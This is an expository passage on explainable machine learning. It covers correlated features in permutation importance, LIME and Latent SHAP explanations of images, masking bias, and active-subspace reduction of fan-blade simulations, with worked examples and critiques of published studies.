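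Shuffling a feature can also exaggerate its importance, because it creates combinations of values that never occur. If a model includes sex and pregnancy, for example, some shuffled records will describe pregnant men. In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated ten features, two of them strongly correlated. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above three others with the same effect on the outcome, and often above one whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models ranked them correctly. The flexible models predicted poorly on the impossible combinations because they had no training data near them, so shuffling caused large errors.

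### Four models with fewer features

Three of the four models that Flora and colleagues studied use logistic regression to predict whether a storm will bring severe hail, severe wind or a tornado. They take 113 features from the Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental set of storm forecasts. The fourth is a random forest that uses 30 features to predict whether a road surface will freeze. In *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) had already found that explanation methods often disagree on models of this kind. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features but gave only two or three of them the same rank.

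The researchers first removed features by hand. In the storm data, averages over a storm's area often had a correlation of at least 0.7 with measures of its intensity, so they dropped the averages. In the road data, they removed many radiation features that were correlated with temperature. They then fitted a logistic regression that minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where βⱼ is the weight of feature j. As in sparse PCA, the penalty (known as L1 regularisation) makes many weights exactly zero. If two features are nearly identical, one of them usually ends up with no weight. The researchers kept only features with nonzero weights, which left 13 for tornadoes, 31 for hail and 11 for roads.

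The forecasts were practically as good as before. The hail and tornado models also became simpler, in that the sum of the effects of single features came closer to reproducing the predictions. The wind and road models hardly changed in this respect.

### Testing the rankings on retrained models

Flora and colleagues call a ranking faithful if each feature's importance matches its contribution to the model's performance. This differs from a surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate agrees with the original model.

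To test faithfulness, they drew 5,000 random subsets of the features in each dataset, trained a new model on each subset and scored its forecasts. For each subset, they also added up the importance that each explanation method assigned to its features. If a method is faithful, subsets with higher totals should produce better forecasts. They measured this relationship with a rank correlation and the R² of a fitted curve.

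Larger subsets tend to have both higher total importance and better forecasts, so even a method that gave every feature the same importance would show a positive correlation. The study does not report this baseline.

The test also uses 5,000 new models instead of the one the method explained. If a model gives two thermometers weights of 3 and −2, permutation importance correctly shows that this model depends heavily on both. But a new model with either thermometer alone would predict almost as well, so the method would score worse on the test for describing the original model correctly. Flora and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures neither importance to one model nor importance across all good models.

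According to the study's abstract, SHAP, LIME and similar methods were generally more faithful than permutation methods before the reduction, and traditional permutation importance was the most faithful afterwards. In the detailed results, however, traditional permutation importance was already among the most faithful methods before the reduction, especially for roads, while a variant that starts with every feature shuffled and restores one at a time did worse. After the reduction, traditional permutation importance, SHAP and the logistic regression weights were all consistently among the best.

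The researchers suggest that correlations between features do less harm when the features are good predictors. In the road data, the average correlation between a feature and the outcome was 0.19, about the same as the 0.20 between features. In the storm data, it was 0.10–0.12, compared with 0.22 between features.

Faithfulness scores were generally lower after the reduction. With all 113 features, a few accounted for most of the performance, so nearly any sensible ranking could separate strong subsets from weak ones. The remaining features contributed more evenly and were harder to rank. The test therefore gives little reason to think explanations became more faithful overall, even if some methods improved relative to others.

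A method that does well on this test can still be poor at choosing a short list of features. On the original tornado data, models trained on the top five features from traditional permutation importance performed worse than those trained on the top five from most other methods.

### Why the methods agreed better

To measure disagreement, Flora and colleagues took the interquartile range of each feature's ranks across nine or ten methods and averaged it over the top ten features, giving more weight to the highest-ranked. This average fell more than tenfold for the hail model, from 30.14 to 2.82, and by a factor of two to three for the other three models. The printed formula cannot produce a value as high as 30, but the figures make sense as a weighted average measured in ranks.

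Shorter lists leave less room for disagreement, as the researchers note. If every method ranked features at random, the spread would shrink roughly in proportion to the number of features, by a factor of 3.6 for hail, 2.7 for roads and 8.7 for tornadoes. Only the improvement for hail is clearly larger. The other improvements may still be real, because the original rankings were far from random. A comparison with equally short lists of randomly chosen features would be needed to separate the effect of removing correlations from the effect of having fewer ranks.

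Much of the improvement for hail came from the top two features. In the original model, the maximum radar reflectivity at a height of 3–5 km had a median rank of 1, although some methods ranked it near the bottom. It was strongly correlated with better predictors of hail, such as updraft strength, and the model had learned the opposite of its real effect to compensate for them. As with the weights of 3 and −2, shuffling this feature alone caused large errors because it no longer offset the others. Restoring it while the correlated features remained shuffled did little to reduce the errors.

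Both results were correct answers to different questions about the original model. The reduced model has no such feature, which removes both the disagreement and the information that the original model depended on this balance.

The most important features also changed. For tornadoes and wind, they had mainly been averages of conditions near the ground, such as rotation and wind speed. In the reduced models, they were mainly measures of intensity higher in the storm, such as hail size and radar reflectivity. Some of this change was inevitable because the researchers had removed the averages by hand. Meteorologists could find either list plausible, and they cannot use performance to determine which features matter more in real storms because the forecasts were equally good.

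### Adjusting the ranking of heart measurements

In *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods*, Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2023) keep the correlated features and adjust their ranking. They trained five types of classifier to predict a person's sex from nine heart measurements, using data from 2,000 people. All five were about 84% accurate, and SHAP always ranked the mass of the left ventricle first, but each model's full ranking was different. The volume of blood left in the right ventricle after a contraction ranked second or third in three models and eighth in the other two.

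Their method removes the top feature, retrains the model and ranks the remaining features again, repeating this until two are left. In each round, it divides each feature's rank by the number of features still in the model. It then adds up each feature's fractions, and the feature with the lowest total ranks first.

In the decision tree, the volume of the full right ventricle ranked third of nine features, then first of eight once left ventricular mass was removed, for a total of 3/9 + 1/8 = 0.46. The ventricle's volume after contraction ranked second of nine, second of eight and then first of seven, for a total of 2/9 + 2/8 + 1/7 = 0.62. The two therefore swapped places. The method would also raise the ranking of a second thermometer that the model had ignored, because it would move to the top once the first was removed.

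A feature's total grows with each round it stays in the model, so the adjusted ranking mostly follows the order of removal. Each round also explains a new model, so the final ranking does not describe the original model.

The adjustment reduced the number of different rankings from five to three. The researchers also compared the decision tree's rankings with published differences between male and female hearts. SHAP's ranking differed from these on 11 of the 36 pairs of features, and the adjusted ranking on seven. This comparison measures how accurately the rankings describe hearts rather than how faithfully they describe the classifier.

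As a check, Salih and colleagues replaced the nine measurements with four principal components, which explain 95% of the variance. SHAP then ranked the components in the same order in four of the five models, and the adjustment changed nothing in those four. This supports the idea that correlation had caused much of the disagreement. However, four components have only 24 possible orders, while nine features have 362,880, so the models were also much more likely to agree by chance. The component with the least variance of the four ranked second in every model, another example of variance being a poor guide to importance.

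### What a dropped feature can hide

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, distinguish a feature's importance to a particular model from its importance to the prediction task. Shuffling a feature measures its importance to the model, while dropping it and retraining measures its importance to the task, which is close to zero if another feature carries the same information. The good forecasts from the reduced weather models therefore show that the dropped features were not needed for prediction, but those features may still have been causes of the weather.

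Suppose the risk of ice is C + S, where C measures how cold the air is and S how clear the sky is. Both are standardised, with a correlation of 0.9. If an analyst drops S, the best linear model is 1.9C, which still explains 95% of the variance in risk. Anyone reading this model would think that cold has almost twice its real effect and that the sky has none. On a cold but cloudy night, with C = 1 and S = −1, the true value is 0 but the model predicts 1.9. Such nights are rare in the data, so they hardly affect the model's average performance.

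Which of two correlated features is kept may depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are collinear, no ranking can simultaneously reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put all features in order. If two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half of the time. In their analysis of gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, the favoured feature's importance is 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them. This ratio is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9. With L1 regularisation, the ratio is infinite because the other feature's importance is zero.

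Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging feature importance over at least 25 retrained models, so that interchangeable features come out as tied. Selecting features with L1 regularisation before explaining the model instead chooses among them once, and all later explanations may agree simply because the other features have been removed. *Modelling convective cell occurrence in proximity to cold fronts* (2026), which cut 60 predictors of storm cells to 12, warns that a feature with little importance to the model may still matter to the outcome.

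Another option is to keep the model unchanged and shuffle correlated features together, as *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* recommends. In the road example, moving both thermometers' readings to the same new record raises the error by 2, whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 3 and −2, so temperature again ranks above wind. *Explainable Deep Learning for Probabilistic Nowcasting of Radar Reflectivity in Tornadic Storms* (2026) applies this method to a neural network, with groups such as radar images from different times and variables for conditions near the ground. The analyst has to choose the groups, and the result does not show which thermometer the model uses.

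## Images explained by regions and named attributes

Analysts also commonly explain image classifiers by grouping pixels in the explanation, while the model still receives every pixel. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixel positions. If the analyst divides it into 50 regions of about 1,000 pixels each, there are only 50 regions to turn on or off, much as with the zones of a spectrum. A newer method, Latent SHAP, replaces regions with named attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing a hat". Neither kind of explanation can show an effect that its chosen regions or attributes cannot express.

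### How LIME fits a formula to an image

Explaining images by regions became common with LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They separate the features a model uses from an "interpretable representation", a list of zeros and ones that a person can read. For an image, each entry stands for a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels. A 1 means that the patch looks as it does in the original, and a 0 means that it is greyed out. LIME then works as follows:

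1. Divide the image x into regions.
2. Draw random lists z′ of zeros and ones, and build the altered image z that belongs to each list.
3. Run the model on every altered image and record the probability f(z) of the class in question.
4. Give each altered image a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear formula g that predicts f(z) from the zeros and ones.

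The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

The first term measures how poorly the formula approximates the model near the original image, and the second measures the formula's complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω infinite for any formula with more than K nonzero weights, so K is a strict limit on the length of the explanation. Because finding the best K regions exactly would take too long, LIME selects them with an L1 penalty, like the one that reduced the number of weather features, and then fits their weights by least squares.

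Fifty regions can be combined in about 10¹⁵ ways. LIME samples only a tiny fraction of these combinations, but in 2016 it still took around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image network from Google.

### A photograph with three regions

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a photograph shows a wolf, and the photograph has three regions: the animal, the snow and some trees. Greying out the trees never changes the output, so four cases are enough to describe the model's output for this photograph, with the animal and the snow each either visible or greyed out.

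| Animal | Snow | Model's output | LIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.10 | −0.03 |

If an altered image loses half its weight with each greyed-out region, the best linear fit to all eight combinations is

g = −0.03 + 0.6 · snow + 0.3 · animal + 0 · trees

According to this formula, the snow matters twice as much as the animal. The formula fits well, with a weighted R² of 0.96, but it hides the interaction between the two regions. Snow alone raises the output by 0.4 and the animal alone by 0.1, while both together raise it by 0.8. A linear formula has no term for the extra 0.3, so the fit spreads it over the two weights. With K = 1, the formula becomes 0.17 + 0.6 · snow. Its R² is still 0.77, but a reader would conclude that the animal is irrelevant.

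The weights 0.6 and 0.3 also differ from the Shapley values, which are 0.55 and 0.25 and add up to the full difference of 0.8. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of formula but weights the combinations so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how explanations affect people's trust in a bad classifier. They deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group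 looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change.

The explanation showed the students where the evidence was, but they identified it as snow themselves. A classifier that responded to any bright area at the bottom of the picture would have produced much the same explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give a more extreme example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The presence or absence of regions cannot explain this model, because greying out one region leaves the tint in all the others.

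The LIME paper measured fidelity on text, where each word is a natural unit. For classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words per prediction, LIME found more than 90% of those words. An image has no natural units, so the explanation depends on how someone divides the image into regions.

### Moving the borders

The clearest evidence on region borders comes from scanned documents. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026) trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to sort pages into 16 categories. They then used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, varying only how LIME divided the page. They compared Quickshift and SLIC, general algorithms that group pixels by colour and position, with regular grids and the text boxes found by character-recognition software.

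| Regions | Consistency | R² of the formula | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

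Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs on the same page. For the deletion score, the researchers blacked out regions from most to least important and averaged the model's confidence along the way, so a lower score is better. For the insertion score, they started with a black page and restored the regions in the same order, so a higher score is better.

The 4 × 4 grid, whose borders don't depend on what is on the page, gave the most consistent explanations, probably because it has only 16 regions and fewer regions need fewer samples. Telnoff and colleagues also found that consistency fell as the number of regions rose, and that adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the explanations less consistent than SLIC's. Consistency alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a particular set of borders.

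The text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores. But adding the rest of the page as a single region lowered insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised deletion from 0.031 to 0.359, while R² hardly changed. One very large region can therefore affect these scores more than any difference in how well the formula fits.

The R² values matter more for deciding whether to read the explanation at all. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses LIME with 1,200 altered versions of each image and warns that the coefficients are not explanations if the formula approximates the model poorly. With SLIC, the formula for the scanned pages accounted for only 22% of the variation in the model's output.

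These formulas are also less local than LIME's name implies. Telnoff and colleagues switched each region on or off with equal probability, so on a page with 100 regions, about 95% of the altered pages would have between 40 and 60 regions blacked out. The formula therefore describes how the model behaves on pages with about half their regions blacked out. Weighting the samples by their distance from the original page changes this little, because almost all of them are about equally far from it.

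The choice of region borders can also determine whether an explanation reveals a fault. Many pages in this dataset carry identification codes that reveal their category, and earlier studies had found that models exploit them. Explanations based on text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. SLIC ranked it among the top five regions on only five of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues suggest that SLIC merges the small code with the surrounding background. Splitting the code across regions may do as much harm. If a code spans three regions and the model can still recognise it from any two, blacking out one region changes little.

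### Images with holes in them

Greying or blacking out a region to remove information also adds a shape to the image, which can change the model's prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches of ordinary photographs, which shifted a ResNet-50's predictions towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content, even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first.

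LIME has the same problem because it fits its formula to such predictions. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the same images with eight masking colours, then compared the most important regions across all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, these regions agreed barely more than randomly selected ones. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest also changed the network's predictions no faster than removing random ones.

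That second result casts doubt on deletion scores in general. If blacking out any part of an image disrupts the model, every ranking gets a low score. Quickshift's results on the scanned pages fit this pattern, since the model's average confidence was about as low when regions were restored (0.080) as when they were removed (0.073).

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Leaving the region out.** A vision transformer splits an image into patches and processes them as a set, so Jain and colleagues could simply drop the unwanted ones. The predictions then stayed related to what remained visible. This works only if the model in use is a transformer.
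- **Retraining.** Jain and colleagues also retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches missing, which reduced the bias. The explanation then applies to the retrained network.
- **Painting in new content.** *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model. If the gap is in a snowfield, however, the most plausible filling is more snow, and the region will wrongly appear unimportant.
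- **Correcting the output.** Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a model classifies as "healthy" after they mask irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. They leave the model as it is and adjust its raw class scores z to Wz + b.

The correction by Sridhar and colleagues takes little computation, and it improved the rankings from both LIME and SHAP on brain scans. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the model's prediction for the complete image. Some masked images no longer show the tumour, but their target is still "tumour". The correction may therefore restore some predictions whose evidence has been removed, and LIME then explains the corrected model rather than the original.

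### From regions to named attributes

Even with perfect borders and no masking bias, a highlighted mouth does not show whether the model responded to a smile, to lipstick or to the shape of the face. One could instead compute Shapley values for named attributes. SHAP then requires the model's prediction for, say, the same face without the smile, which in turn requires an image of that face. *Human-interpretable model explainability* (2020) obtains meaningful features with methods that can also map them back to the original input, such as networks that translate one kind of image into another. Most lists of attributes cannot be mapped back in this way, because countless images fit a description such as "smiling, no hat".

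Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) propose a way around this in *Latent SHAP*. Their method needs only a one-way function h that turns an input into attributes, such as a second network trained to recognise smiles and hats. It assumes that inputs and attributes are statistically related, so that predictions for real inputs can stand in for the prediction that a list of attributes would receive. The algorithm has eight steps:

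1. Draw a set of background inputs, such as other photographs.
2. Use h to convert them into attributes.
3. Mix the input with the background, once at the level of pixels and once at the level of attributes. An attribute mixture might combine the smile of the face in question with the hat and hair colour of another.
4. Apply both the model and h to the pixel mixtures. This gives a reference table in which each row has a list of attributes and a prediction.
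5. Measure how similar each attribute mixture is to each row of the table.
6. Estimate the prediction for the mixture as an average over the rows, in which more similar rows count for more.
7. For each combination of known attributes, average these estimates over the background.
8. Fit a linear formula to the averages, as Kernel SHAP does.

Latent SHAP differs from LIME in the sixth step. LIME runs the model on every altered image it uses, but Latent SHAP never runs the model on an image in which only the smile has changed. It computes Shapley values for a surrogate that predicts from attributes alone, so the explanation is only as faithful as that surrogate. The fourth step also reintroduces unrealistic images by mixing pixels from two faces, and both the model and h may give unreliable outputs for these images.

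As printed, the averaging favors similar rows only weakly. Similarity is exp(−D² / σ²), which lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are proportional to e raised to that similarity, so a perfect match can count at most e ≈ 2.7 times as much as a row with nothing in common.

Suppose the mixture is "smiling, no hat" and the table has three rows. One matches exactly and has a prediction of 0.8. The other two differ in one attribute each and have predictions of 0.6 and 0.4. With σ = 1, the weights are 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, and the estimate is 0.65, well below 0.8. In a table with thousands of rows, the estimates would move towards the overall average and the contributions would shrink. The software may scale the similarities differently, but the published tests would not reveal the problem. They use cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the contributions.

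### Which tests measure fidelity

The first test uses artificial data with eight variables. The correct class is 1 if the sum of the first four exceeds the sum of the last four, and a logistic regression learned to predict the class with 98.2% accuracy. Bitton and colleagues used PCA as the function h and kept all eight components, so the transformation can be reversed exactly. This let them run ordinary Kernel SHAP on the components and treat its values as the right answer.

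With 200 background samples, Latent SHAP's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to these values over 500 test cases. The researchers then added noise to the components to imitate an imperfect h. With noise below 15% of each component's standard deviation and more than 100 background samples, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.9. A simple alternative, which computes SHAP values for the original variables and puts them through PCA, did very poorly.

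This does measure fidelity, but in an easy case. Eight variables became eight principal components, so the attributes contained everything the model used. The components were also uncorrelated, unlike attributes such as makeup, lipstick and sex, and the model was nearly as simple as a classifier can be.

*Toward practical human-interpretable explanations*, an expanded version published in the journal *Machine Learning* in September 2025, adds a second measurement on dSprites, a set of small artificial images of simple shapes. The factors that generated each image are known, so a reference explanation is again possible. These images are a step closer to real ones, though the known factors still describe each image completely.

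The other applications illustrate the method. In 2022, Bitton and colleagues used 39 other attributes to explain a network that predicts whether annotators had labelled a celebrity's face as attractive. The 2025 version adds applications in language and cybersecurity, with models that include ensembles and large language models. The method is meant for cases like these, where no inverse function is available, but without one there are no correct values to compare the results with.

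There are two reasons to be cautious about the celebrity example. For one face, "high cheekbones" dropped from seventh place to outside the top nine when the background grew from 50 to 150 samples. The network that recognises the attributes also had an F1 score of 82.7%, and its mistakes are unlikely to resemble the small random noise used in the artificial test.

Bitton and colleagues also point out that the contributions agree with the correlations in the labels, such as the one between "heavy makeup" and attractiveness. But a method that averages predictions over faces with similar attributes will tend to reproduce such correlations whenever the model is reasonably accurate, even if the model does not respond to makeup.

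### When the model uses something without a name

Shapley values divide the whole prediction among the terms on the list, with nothing set aside for "other". Imagine a model that gives 0.8 to every face in front of a studio backdrop and 0.4 to every other face, and ignores all else. The attribute list has no entry for backdrops. Half of the faces wear heavy makeup, and 90% of these have a backdrop, compared with 10% of the rest. A perfect average over similar faces then gives

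with makeup: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

without makeup: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

The overall average is 0.6, so makeup receives a contribution of +0.16, although adding or removing it would not change the model's output. If backdrops were unrelated to every attribute on the list, all the contributions would be zero, and the explanation would be uninformative but less misleading.

A simple check compares the model's prediction with the estimate from the attributes. For a face with a backdrop but no makeup, the gap is 0.8 − 0.44 = 0.36, which shows that something is missing. For a face with both, the gap is only 0.04, so the estimate fits best where the explanation is wrong. Over all the faces, the attributes account for 64% of the variance in the model's output, which would raise suspicion. If makeup and backdrops went together 99% of the time, the figure would be 96%, and few analysts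 would investigate further.

*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2026) examines methods that find their own concepts instead of using a prepared list. By the paper's new measure, several leading methods that had passed earlier faithfulness tests do not represent their models faithfully. Kumar also compared this measure with others by making explanations increasingly random, and only the new measure consistently gave lower scores in response.

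In the original example, the faces that could show whether the model relies on makeup or the backdrop are the 5% with makeup but no backdrop. The model gives them 0.4, the same as faces with neither, whereas the two values would differ if makeup contributed. An analyst would look for such photographs only after suspecting the backdrop. A map of regions could prompt that suspicion by highlighting the area behind the head, although it could not identify what was there.

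## Engineering simulations reduced to their influential directions

In image explanations, analysts choose the regions or attributes before they know what the model depends on. Engineers who study simulations can instead find the combinations of inputs that change the output most, and use these as new variables. In a study of aircraft-engine fan blades, this method reduced 25 design variables to two, and a plot of the results showed a pattern that the engineers could explain physically.

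### Why engineers use surrogates

An engineer simulates airflow past a new fan blade by solving the equations of fluid flow on a grid of more than a million cells. Each change to the blade requires another run. With 25 design variables, testing every combination of just two values per variable would take about 34 million runs. Engineers therefore run the simulation a few hundred times, train a surrogate model on the results, and use its much faster predictions to explore other designs.

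This kind of surrogate is built for speed and need not be easy to interpret. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists neural networks, Gaussian processes and random forests among the common choices. These surrogates can be as opaque as the simulation. An engineer can query one thousands of times and still not see which changes to a blade raise its efficiency, or whether the pattern makes physical sense. Palar and colleagues also warn that an explanation of the surrogate applies to the simulation only where the surrogate is accurate.

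### Variance is not influence

PCA is a poor way to shorten the list of inputs. Suppose a simulation has two independent inputs, x₁ with a variance of 100 and x₂ with a variance of 1, and its output is f = x₂. The first principal component is x₁, which explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the input variance. If an analyst keeps only this component, the best surrogate always predicts the average output, so its R² is 0.

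Standardising the inputs does not solve the problem. Both variances are then 1, and PCA provides no basis for ranking one input above the other because it never uses the output. The same problem arises when analysts apply PCA to the activations of large language models.

Fluid dynamics has a realistic version of this example. Engineers often apply proper orthogonal decomposition, essentially PCA, to snapshots of a flow. It describes each snapshot as a mixture of a few patterns, called modes, and ranks the modes by energy, which corresponds to variance. In *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the flow around a cylinder and an aerofoil and found that the modes with the most energy did not necessarily have the most influence on the output of interest.

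### Directions from gradients

The active subspace method replaces the variance of the inputs with the slope of the output. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, set out its theory. The gradient ∇f is the vector of the output's slopes with respect to each input. If w is a direction of length 1, the output changes at the rate wᵀ∇f along it. This rate can be positive for some inputs and negative for others, so the method squares it before averaging:

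mean[(wᵀ∇f)²] = wᵀCw, where C = mean[∇f ∇fᵀ]

The outer product ∇f ∇fᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of slopes. Finding the w that maximizes wᵀCw is the same problem as in PCA, so the solutions are again the eigenvectors of C.

Each eigenvalue λ is now the mean squared slope of the output along its eigenvector. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace. The analyst takes the first n of them as the columns of a matrix W and approximates f(x) by g(Wᵀx), a function of only n variables.

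For f = x₂, the gradient is (0, 1) everywhere, so C = [[0, 0], [0, 1]], with eigenvalues 1 and 0. The leading eigenvector is (0, 1), so the method keeps x₂ and drops x₁ without losing any information about f.

Constantine and colleagues also prove a bound on the error. If g is the average output over all inputs with the same values of the n new variables, then

mean[(f − g)²] ≤ K · (λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ)

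where m is the number of original inputs and K depends only on how the inputs are distributed. Small discarded eigenvalues therefore guarantee a small error in the output. The variance that PCA discards offers no such guarantee.

The example f = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) shows why combining inputs can be better than selecting some of them. Ranking the inputs by influence puts x₁ first, but dropping x₂ would cause errors. The gradient always points in the direction (0.7, 0.3), so f can be computed exactly from the single variable 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂.

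Engineers normally rescale the inputs to a common range first, because a slope depends on the units. In the two-input example, if the output is changed to f = x₂ + 0.1x₁, the squared slopes are 1 for x₂ and 0.01 for x₁. But each input contributes a variance of 1 to the output, because x₁ varies much more than x₂. Rescaling both inputs to a variance of 1 makes their slopes equal.

In practice, the analyst calculates gradients at randomly chosen inputs, averages their outer products and looks for a large gap between successive eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If the gap comes after the second eigenvalue, two directions are enough, and the analyst can plot the output against them.

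### Sliced inverse regression

A perfect reduction would lose nothing about the output. Statisticians call this ideal sufficient dimension reduction. For an output y, it requires that

distribution of y given x = distribution of y given Wᵀx

The reduced variables are sufficient if someone who knows them would learn nothing more about y from the original inputs. The full set of inputs always meets this condition, so the aim is to find the smallest set of combinations that does. In the example, x₂ is sufficient for f = x₂ and x₁ is not. A simulation without randomness always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the condition becomes f(x) = g(Wᵀx) exactly.

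Sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, looks for such combinations without gradients. It standardises the inputs, sorts the runs by their output and divides them into slices. It then averages the inputs within each slice and takes the leading eigenvectors of

Σ (Nₛ / N) μₛμₛᵀ

where μₛ is the average input in slice s, Nₛ the number of runs in that slice and N the total number of runs. Ordinary regression predicts outputs from inputs, while this method asks which inputs are typical of each level of output.

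Suppose the two inputs are normally distributed and the analyst makes four equal slices. For f = x₂, the averages of the standardised x₂ from the lowest slice to the highest are −1.27, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.27. The method keeps x₂ because its average changes across the slices, while the average of x₁ is about 0 in all four.

Sliced inverse regression fails for f = x₂². Every slice contains both positive and negative values of x₂, which cancel out, so the average in each slice is near 0. The active subspace method still works, because the slope 2x₂ has a mean square of 4 even though its average is 0. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (2017) shows more generally that sliced inverse regression may find only some of the few input combinations a simulation depends on, even with unlimited data.

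### A fan blade with 25 design variables

Palar and colleagues cite a 2018 study of a fan blade, led by Pranay Seshadri, as an example of how active subspaces can reveal whether a relationship is curved. *Supporting Multi-point Fan Design with Dimension Reduction* (Seshadri, Yuchi and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with three blades, describes the method and its results in detail. The 25 variables are five changes of shape at each of five heights along the blade. The changes include sweep, skew and the camber (curvature) at the front and back edges. The outputs are the fan's efficiency and its pressure ratio, which measures how much it compresses the air.

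The researchers had no gradients from the simulation. Estimating one by changing each variable slightly would take 26 runs, so 548 runs would give only 21 gradients, fewer than the number of inputs. They instead fitted a quadratic formula to all the runs:

f(x) ≈ ½xᵀAx + cᵀx + e

This has 351 coefficients, and its gradient is simply Ax + c. With every input spread evenly between −1 and 1, averaging the outer product gives

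C = ⅓A² + ccᵀ

The paper prints 4/3 where it should print 1/3. The value 4/3 would be correct for a quadratic without the factor ½. If the software used the printed formulas, it gave curvature four times the correct weight.

| Blade | Simulation runs | Runs per coefficient | Directions needed | Efficiency along them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 548 | 1.56 | 2 | Curved |
| B | 381 | 1.09 | 1 | Nearly linear |
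| C | 547 | 1.56 | 2 | Curved |

For Blades A and C, the pressure ratio was nearly linear along its own leading directions, while efficiency followed a curve. Seshadri and colleagues found that moving through the active subspace mainly changes the blade's camber. The shock wave that forms in fast flow can help or harm efficiency depending on the camber, which explains the curve. They attribute Blade B's straighter efficiency trend to its lower speed.

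The result for Blade B is less certain than the others because it had only 1.09 runs per coefficient, and Seshadri and colleagues recommend at least 1.5 to avoid overfitting. The paper also identifies the low-speed blade inconsistently, as Blade B in the results and as Blade C in an earlier passage.

To reduce the number of runs, the researchers then searched for the directions and a polynomial at the same time, choosing both to minimise

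Σ [f(xᵢ) − g(Uᵀxᵢ)]²

where U contains the directions and g is the polynomial. For Blade A, 150 to 200 runs were enough to recover a similar picture. A cubic polynomial on two directions, found with 250 runs, matched the simulated efficiencies with an R² of 0.9929. The typical error was therefore about 8% of the standard deviation of efficiency. The paper does not state whether this figure covers only runs left out of the fit. Overfitting is less of a concern here, however, because two directions and a cubic of this kind have about 62 adjustable numbers instead of 351.

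Sliced inverse regression did less well on 200 runs from Blade A, perhaps partly because efficiency is curved and the method is weak with symmetric functions. It still came closer to the active subspace than three other statistical methods. The joint search came closest of all, but the comparison favoured it because both the search and the reference active subspace assumed a quadratic.

The reduced variables also helped with a design decision. Seshadri and colleagues simulated Blade C at cruise as well as at sea level and compared the two active subspaces. Designs that were efficient at cruise tended to have more camber at both edges, while those efficient at sea level had less. The sea-level designs differed in efficiency by only 0.5% at sea level but by 3.06% at cruise. The original blade was a reasonable compromise between the two.

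Each point on such a plot represents many blade designs, because designers can vary the blade along the other 23 directions while keeping the two active variables fixed. This gives them some freedom to meet other requirements with little effect on efficiency. But different outputs can have different active subspaces. *AeroVR* (2019) notes that efficiency and pressure ratio did in the earlier fan study, so a change that barely affects efficiency may still alter the pressure ratio.

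### Where the gradients come from

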